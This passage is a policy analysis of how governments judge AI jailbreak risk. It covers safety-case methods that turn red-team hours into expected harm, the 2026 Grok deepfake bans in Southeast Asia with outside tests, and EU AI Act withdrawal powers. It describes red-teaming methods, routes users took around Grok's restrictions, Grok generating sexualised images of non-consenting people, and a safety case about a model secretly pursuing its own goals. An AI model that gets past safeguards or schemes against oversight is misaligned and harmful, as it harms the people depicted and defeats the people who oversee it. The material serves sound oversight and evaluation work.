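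A jailbreak score has the same limitation. A technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's live servers than against one that answers customers' questions, but it gets the same score in both cases. A government would repeat the mistake if it ordered a shutdown at, for example, CJS-3 without asking whether anyone was using the jailbreak or how quickly the developer could fix it.

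Resilient Cyber also objects to letting AI companies control the scale used to rate their own models. It would prefer an established security body such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he isn't neutral, but the concern is sound. The Frontier Model Forum includes companies other than Anthropic, and a company will find it harder to skew a rubric that its competitors also use. But the forum's members are all AI developers, and they all benefit if jailbreaks receive low scores. The framework also covers only cybersecurity, so it excludes jailbreaks like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, which produced guidance on a chemical weapon.

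## A safety case: from the cost of an attack to expected harm

A severity score rates one jailbreak. A regulator deciding whether a model should stay on the market also needs to know how much harm people are likely to do with it, given its safeguards and the jailbreaks that attackers will probably find. A safety case is a written argument that this harm is acceptably low in a stated setting. The developer makes one overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

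*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. HSE, the British safety regulator, says it is an offence to operate an offshore installation without a current safety case that HSE has accepted.

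This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the company that creates the risk, and the regulator looks for gaps in the company's argument. A rulebook can list the valves and alarms that every platform must have, but the operator knows best how its own platform could fail. AI developers likewise know more than officials about how their own systems could fail.

### UK AISI's five steps

In 2025 UK AISI set out a similar approach for AI safeguards. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes five steps for a developer:

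1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that block harmful output, those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the rest working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, with third parties either producing or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
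5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

Anthropic covered much of this for Fable 5, but its case was weakest on the fifth step. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of expert attack but did not show why several days would be enough to keep the harm acceptably low.

The principles don't give a formula for that step either, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. The paper, written partly by UK AISI researchers, shows how a hypothetical developer could turn red-team results into an estimate of harm and compare that estimate with a limit.

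### From hours of effort to harm

The developer's overall claim is that the safeguarded model adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm, *T*, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The developer must also define the attackers. Clymer and colleagues choose novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

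Experts then write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to fulfil them. The testers can reword the requests, split them up and tackle them in any order. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading the safeguards. This curve is much more informative than a statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because it also shows how quickly partial successes add up.

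Banning red-teamers would use up time they could spend looking for jailbreaks, so the developer measures the effect of account bans separately. During the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for methods the testers can't legally use.

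The total effort goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, and the average damage from a successful one, *D*. They also estimate how the chance of success, *p*(*t*), rises with the time *t* that an attacker invests, and how much time attackers are willing to invest, which is a probability distribution *f*(*t*). The expected harm per year is

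*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* once for a world with the safeguarded model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm the model adds.

In this model, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker with an unrestricted model would make three useful requests a day, or 90 in 30 days. If the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards for those 90 requests takes another 20 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 50 days as after 30 days without safeguards. Some attackers will have given up by then, and *f*(*t*) determines how many.

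The developer releases the model only if the added harm is below *T*. After release, the red team keeps looking for new jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, as real attackers would. If the harm predicted from its results exceeds *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

### An invented example

A small table can show a simplified version of the model with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse an AI model for cyberattacks. Jailbreaking it raises each person's chance of success from 1% to 5%, and a successful attack does $2 million of damage on average. The regulator and the developer have agreed to limit added harm to $5 million per year.

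| | A bypass takes many hours | A shared technique takes minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Willing to make the effort | 5%, or 50 people | 80%, or 800 people |
| Left after bans stop half | 25 | 400 |
| Added successful attacks | 1 | 16 |
| Added harm per year | $2 million | $32 million |

The added harm is well within the limit with the slow bypass but more than six times the limit with the shared technique, although the model is the same. The $32 million estimate may be too low, because an attacker whose first attempt works leaves the developer few blocked requests to notice. If bans stopped only 10% of the 800 people, 720 would remain and the added harm would be almost $58 million.

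The calculation also works backwards from a limit on expected harm. A limit of $5 million allows 2.5 added attacks, which corresponds to about 62 people getting past both the safeguards and the bans. If bans stop half of those who bypass the safeguards, a bypass must take enough effort to deter at least 87.5% of would-be misusers. Testers can check whether the hours they needed meet that requirement, provided someone has estimated how many people would give up after that long.

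The example can also give a deadline for repairs. If the shared technique works for one month before the developer fixes it, the year's added harm is about $4.5 million. After roughly five weeks, it passes $5 million.

### Red-teamers and real attackers

The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the red team resembles the attackers. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be better than the attackers, so that the test overstates the danger. The developer should hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. No one on the red team should own shares in the company. Its members should have at least as much access to the system and information about it as an attacker would.

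The tests of Fable 5 didn't fully meet these conditions, since participants in the bug bounty had less access than real attackers. A developer could still use such results in a safety case but would have to add a generous allowance for what better-equipped people might have found.

The focus on novices is a bigger problem for a model like Fable 5. The argument includes the claim that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices. But in June the US government's stated fear was that foreign military intelligence would use the model, and an intelligence service has far more than $30,000 to spend. The safety case would need a separate section for such attackers, with a different red team and different estimates of persistence. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, outlines a related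 idea called "safeguard levels", which would combine results from all of a deployment's safeguards to judge whether they are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

Even a novice might be able to afford a jailbreak. FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost for Fable 5 is about $14,000, less than half of the novice's maximum budget, though the true cost could be much higher.

A representative set of requests is also hard to write for cybersecurity, because there are so many ways to do harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing on malware tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work. If nobody can jailbreak the model for those, it is probably safe on the rest. Fable 5 would have done badly on such a test, because the jailbreaks found in the public bounty worked on this kind of simple, dual-use task. A regulator who relied on this test might have kept the model offline over requests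 that posed little danger. Clymer and colleagues warn more generally that evaluations risk "crying wolf" if they are too conservative.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Nobody has good data on how many would-be attackers give up after ten hours, or on how much damage the others do. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is generally better than no model.

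Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried a similar calculation with figures for real cybercrime. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They concluded that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a limit they took from Californian and New York law, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under ordinary public access.

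The 1.5% target is much less precise than it looks. The 90% confidence interval for the global cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because expected harm scales with that cost, this range alone moves the target from about 7% down to 0.7%. The estimates for each type of attack are the researchers' own assumptions, chosen to add up to the global total. The $1 billion legal figure is also for a single incident, whereas the researchers' figure is an annual total.

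The estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders, although a model that finds vulnerabilities helps people repair them. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, which defenders may be able to counter with their own AI. If they countered all of these attacks, about $18 billion of the added harm would remain. Anterola and colleagues therefore have reasonable support, within their model of expected harm, for saying that unrestricted public access would exceed the limit. They are much less sure whether access for vetted users would exceed it, and want audited data on jailbreaks, stolen accounts and failed identity checks to settle the question.

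Numbers this uncertain can still be useful because other people can challenge them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, so it does little to improve later predictions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study that collected estimates from experts and also tried simulating experts with language models, which would make the study cheaper to repeat. Nuclear power and aviation gradually moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment, partly because regulators could use the results.

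A regulator can also rely more on changes in the estimate than on its absolute level. In the invented example, the shared technique would still increase the harm 16-fold if the average damage were $200,000 or $20 million instead of $2 million. That ratio depends only on how many people persist and how many the bans stop. A rule that requires action when the estimate has, say, tripled since the regulator approved the model would avoid much of the argument over damages. The regulator would still need a reasonable starting estimate, since tripling a tiny risk may not matter.

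### When a jailbreak becomes public

The red team's curves show the hours needed by people who have to find their own way past the safeguards. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, those hours no longer apply to anyone who can copy it. Errors in a single tester's results tend to average out across a team, but a published jailbreak reduces the effort for every attacker at once.

In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and makes the safeguards useless, and attackers who are partway through their attempts speed up. With the example settings, harm took three months to exceed the limit. The developer's one-month deadline would therefore leave time to repair the safeguards or, if that failed, to restrict access.

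The three months result from assuming that attackers work slowly. Clymer and colleagues present the method as suitable for various threats, but parts of their argument assume that the attacker is developing a pathogen, which could take months. A cyberattack can be much faster. GPT-5.6 completed most of its attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In such an attack, harm could begin within days of a jailbreak's publication, and one month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues say that the month is arbitrary and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

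The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. That is probably too optimistic, because an easy method may attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. In the invented example, doubling the number of would-be misusers to 2,000 would double the added harm to $64 million a year and leave the developer less than three weeks to make the repair.

The hypothetical developer has some protection against this because it retrains its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. Daily repairs would be a demanding standard. Anthropic took up to 18 days to satisfy the government that it had fixed its safeguards against the technique in Amazon's report, though some of that time went on negotiation.

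### The developer as author

The developer that wants to sell the model also writes the safety case for it. In the outline by Clymer and colleagues, "expert assessment" is the only evidence for several important claims, including that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's estimates are conservative. If the developer chooses the experts, it can influence the result without falsifying any test results.

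*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. That danger is different from jailbreaks, but the case had the same kind of structure as one for jailbreak safeguards. The reviewers found that it never defined "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition. It also didn't make clear whether the "model" included the tools and guardrails around it.

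A main premise of DeepMind's safety case was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers gave the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as a counterexample, since one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. They judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks tested, but only weak support to broader claims about real use. A regulator should expect similar problems in a safety case about jailbreaks, where a developer might easily present good results on one set of requests as proof that the safeguards work on all requests.

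The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or four person-months. Doing the same work during the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline would have required six or seven people working full time, so outside review has to begin before launch.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of release, whereas engineers in other industries develop the safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this criticism because the developer in their safety case keeps testing after release. But they start with a model that is already dangerous, so they don't examine whether the developer could have trained it differently.

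British safety law also requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it can stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Adding this principle would improve a case built around a fixed limit. With the limit alone, the developer in the invented example could stop at $2 million of added harm. The British principle would also require it to make any cheap improvement, such as a $100,000 bounty that was likely to halve that harm.

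### What it would have changed in June 2026

A pre-launch safety case for Fable 5 would have had to include UK AISI's partial jailbreak in its estimate of harm. Officials could then have seen whether a model with a known weakness of that size was still within the limit, and they would have had a baseline for comparison when Amazon reported another weakness on 11 June. Instead, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, they improvised and conveyed their concerns through informal channels.

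For the comparison, red-teamers would first have applied Amazon's technique to the agreed set of harmful requests and measured how many it got the model to answer and how quickly. The output in Amazon's report would have added almost nothing to the estimate of harm, but success on harder tasks could have pushed the estimate above the limit.

A written rule would then have determined what happened next. It could, for example, have given Anthropic three days to run the test and two weeks to repair a weakness that breached the limit, with access restricted to verified users in the meantime. Officials couldn't have demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes over a finding within the limit, and Anthropic would have had to measure a finding before dismissing it. The government would still have needed emergency powers for a jailbreak that was already causing serious damage.

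Someone would have had to set the limit first. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published framework for dangerous capabilities, had no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version had postponed the decision, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and the company added safeguards when GPT-5.5 crossed it in April.

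Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, a trigger that doesn't depend on estimates of damage. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget. The proposal includes a statistical test meant to keep one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but a single success is enough to pass that test. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both met the trigger by April. The trigger would have shown early that Fable 5 needed strong safeguards, but not whether Amazon's technique had weakened them too much.

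UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that limits based on measured safeguard strength would make decisions about access more transparent. For such limits to work across the industry, someone must be able to check the measurements and act on them. Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body has the power to enforce a common limit on all developers. California's AI safety law, for instance, penalises a company for breaking its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared with its competitors.

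## Other governments: Grok's return in Southeast Asia and the EU's power to withdraw models

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. All three restored access within about three weeks. The European Union's powers are slower and more formal. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test an AI model and ask its developer to improve its safeguards or withdraw it from the European market.

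### How three countries restored Grok

Grok could edit photos that users uploaded, and people on Musk's social network X used it to digitally undress strangers. Most of them didn't need a jailbreak. An Indonesian official reported initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Because the problem was mainly weak safeguards rather than attackers defeating strong ones, the case reveals little about how to judge classifiers like Fable 5's, but it does show what three governments accepted as evidence that a company had repaired its safeguards.

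Indonesia was the first to block Grok, on 10 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, describes the block as the first direct intervention by a state against the platform. Malaysia followed a day later. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that the country's communications regulator, MCMC, had sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical protections. X's replies dealt mainly with tools for users to report bad images, which only help after someone has made the image. MCMC found this insufficient because it did not address risks built into Grok's design.

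On 14 January, X announced new restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Philippines blocked Grok two days later.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Restored | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January, confirmed on 23 January |
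| What the company provided | A letter listing types of measures | Explanations and assurances at a meeting | Pledges and information about its changes |
| Official tests before the return | None described | None described | Officials "checked" the safeguards, but gave no method |
| After the return | Continuous checks and the threat of a new block | Monitoring and a warning of firm action | Monitoring of xAI's compliance |

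MCMC said that the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place. On 21 January, Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives for an hour. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Grok can no longer generate explicit content, says Fahmi* (2026), he said afterwards that they had confirmed users could no longer make obscene edits. The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reports that the next day he presented this to Parliament as fact, saying that nobody could misuse the application in this way any more.

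MCMC lifted the block on 23 January. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) attributes the decision to X's explanations and "initial confirmation", and describes no test by officials. The Daily Tribune (2026) notes that the regulator didn't specify the new measures. MCMC had sent the companies guidance on content moderation and security on 16 January, so it may have had a list of requirements to compare with X's answers, but that comparison can't establish whether a safeguard works.

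The Philippines came closest to testing the repair. Mitra (2026) reports in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* that the country's cybercrime agency announced on Tuesday 20 January that it was lifting the ban. In return, xAI had agreed to remove the image-manipulation features that enable deepfakes and to exclude pornography from the local version. The two sides still had to meet to finalise the terms. On Wednesday, the head of the technology department was still saying that Grok could return once the safeguards were ready, according to the Daily Tribune's *DICT eyes lifting Grok ban with protections* (2026).

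Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the department used information from xAI to conclude that the company had dealt with the immediate misuse. But Renato Paraiso, the cybercrime agency's deputy director, also said, "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied." He didn't say how many images officials had tried to make or how often Grok had refused.

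Even the date of the government's technical assessment is uncertain. Newsbytes.PH places it before the ban was lifted, while the Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) places it before the ban was imposed. If the second account is right, officials may have formally assessed only the faulty version. A regulator can avoid this confusion by publishing the date of each test and the version tested.

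Indonesia kept Grok offline longest and was most open about how little it had verified. In a letter to the communications minister, X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, stricter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervision, calling the company's plans "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision". He promised officials would verify and test the measures, and threatened to suspend access again if they found violations, according to The Independent's *Indonesia lets Elon Musk's Grok back online under tight supervision*. Neither report mentions a date for the tests or a result Grok had to achieve.

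None of the three governments has shown that its own tests justified Grok's return, though they may have run some privately. The available accounts indicate only that they accepted the company's description of its repairs and relied on supervision to catch any failure.

### What outside tests found

Two days before Philippine officials restored access, the European non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. That figure doesn't measure how many depicted real people without their consent. A more useful finding was that users could bypass the restrictions by using Grok's website instead of X, or its separate image generator, Grok Imagine.

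Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK tested the restrictions by submitting clothed photos of themselves and each other and asking Grok to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January and with 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. Many prompts stated that the person hadn't consented or was vulnerable. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

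The success rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds, but a drop that large would occur by chance at least one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had improved anything. The second round came after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, so the safeguards still failed on plain requests in at least some countries.

The reporters' location matters because X had announced further restrictions in unspecified places where such images are illegal, and xAI had promised the Philippines a stricter local version. Officials in Manila or Kuala Lumpur could have found out whether Grok was stricter there in an afternoon, with a few volunteers and their photos. If the local version had complied as often as the one Reuters tested in late January, and the attempts were independent, five prompts would almost certainly have exposed the failure, since the chance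 of five refusals in a row would have been about 1 in 270.

Showing that the repair worked would take more effort. Officials would need about 300 refusals in a row to show a failure rate below 1%, as with Anthropic's new classifier. They would also have to test X, the separate website, the app and the image generator.

Comparing Grok with other chatbots gives the opposite result from the comparison Anthropic made for Fable 5. Grok's weak limits let users make images that three of its main rivals refused to make. But specialised "undressing" tools also exist, so the comparison doesn't show that users had no other way to make them.

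After access is restored, regulators can also supervise image misuse more easily than cyberattacks. Victims and bystanders can see a fake photo on X and complain, and Malaysia had recorded 17 reports or complaints about Grok by 22 January. Someone who gets an exploit from a jailbroken model has no reason to show it to anyone. A government that restores a cyber-capable model on the basis of promises therefore can't count on the public to report when those promises fail.

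Public complaints can miss many safeguard failures, even when the outputs are images. In June, WIRED still found sexualised deepfakes of famous women in public creations on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links WIRED found. Hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones, but the report describes users doing both with Grok Imagine.

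### What the EU can do to a model

The EU responded more cautiously to Grok. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The Commission's powers over AI models come from another law, the AI Act, and it couldn't yet use them.

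According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, the developer must also test it against deliberate attacks and reduce any risks found. Fable 5 would almost certainly fall into this category.

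*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the law or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. A Commission regulation adds rules for these evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines.

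Source code could be valuable in a dispute about safeguards because engineers can use it to check which traffic passes through which classifier. Testers who only send prompts see only whether the system blocks those prompts. Engineers with the code might have found out whether the configuration error that kept UK AISI from checking OpenAI's repair also affected GPT-5.5's customers.

After an evaluation, the Commission can move on to the powers in European Commission's *Article 93*. It may request that a developer:

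- comply with the general duties for such models, including technical documentation and a copyright policy
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the Act's wording requires a worrying evaluation before the Commission can request better safeguards, but not before it can request a model's withdrawal. A withdrawal request need only be "necessary and appropriate", a condition that applies to all three kinds of request. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would struggle to justify withdrawing a model when better safeguards would be enough. Still, the Act doesn't specify how serious a jailbreak must be before a model must be withdrawn.

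Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Anthropic's commitments to the US government in June served a similar purpose, but the Commission would have to adopt a formal decision. A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

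Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, and Article 93 took effect on the same date. The Commission therefore couldn't have used either article when the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June. It isn't clear whether the Commission had used them against any model by early December. Until a case becomes public, developers can't know what it will accept as proof of a repair.

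### What developers promise in the EU code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed expectations. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

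Signatories promise safeguards that are robust enough against deliberate attack, including jailbreaking. They must assess whether each safeguard works as planned, how far people can get around it and how likely it is to become less effective. The last requirement is especially relevant to jailbreaks because attack methods keep improving. The chapter requires every signatory to examine the risk of cyber offence, along with the risks of chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

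When the developer releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report containing its evidence. The report describes the safeguards and their limitations, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 contains much of this material. But a developer doesn't have to publish the full report, so the public may see only a summary.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Because the requirement covers evaluations of systemic risk in general, a developer could arguably satisfy it by having outsiders test what the model can do, while only its own staff attack the safeguards. A regulator interested in jailbreaks should check whether the outsiders tested the safeguards.

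After release, signatories give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take legal action against these evaluators for good-faith testing, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are much closer to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want than the confidentiality terms in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties, although they protect only evaluators given access under the code.

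The code sets no pass mark for jailbreak resistance. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains why its safeguards meet them. The AI Office would still have had to decide whether GPT-5.6's safeguards were "robust enough" when UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks within hours.

### Rules, testers and appeals

The three approaches differ most in how much a developer can know before a dispute begins and what it can do afterwards.

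| | Fable 5 in the US | Grok in Southeast Asia | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard written beforehand | No published standard for jailbreaks | Laws on harmful content, but no published test for safeguards | Legal duties and a detailed code, but no pass mark |
| Who tests | CAISI and the NSA, with no published results | Unclear; officials promised or mentioned checks | The developer, outside evaluators and, if it chooses, the AI Office |
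| Ways to contest a decision | No appeal process in the letters; a customer sued | Negotiation; the announcements mention no appeal | A right to respond, then the EU courts |

Malaysia's regulator put its demands in writing and gave X two chances to answer before it blocked Grok, which is more notice than Anthropic says it had in June. The US executive order on new models has since led to a framework with benchmarks, but the benchmarks are classified. Developers in Europe can read their duties in advance, though they have to guess how the Commission will apply them.

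The EU is also the only one of the three with a published procedure for outside testing that covers both the developer's evidence and the regulator's own investigation. But the AI Office is allowed, not required, to evaluate a model. If it lacks the staff or time, it will depend on the developer's report, much as the governments in Southeast Asia depended on X.

Developers have stronger procedural rights in the EU than Anthropic had in June. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives AI developers the same rights that companies have under the EU's product-safety rules. Those rules require authorities to give the exact grounds for a measure and normally to allow at least ten working days for a response. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. In urgent cases, though, EU authorities can act first and hear the company afterwards.

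A developer can then challenge a binding decision in the EU courts. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. Such cases often take more than a year, whereas Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months.
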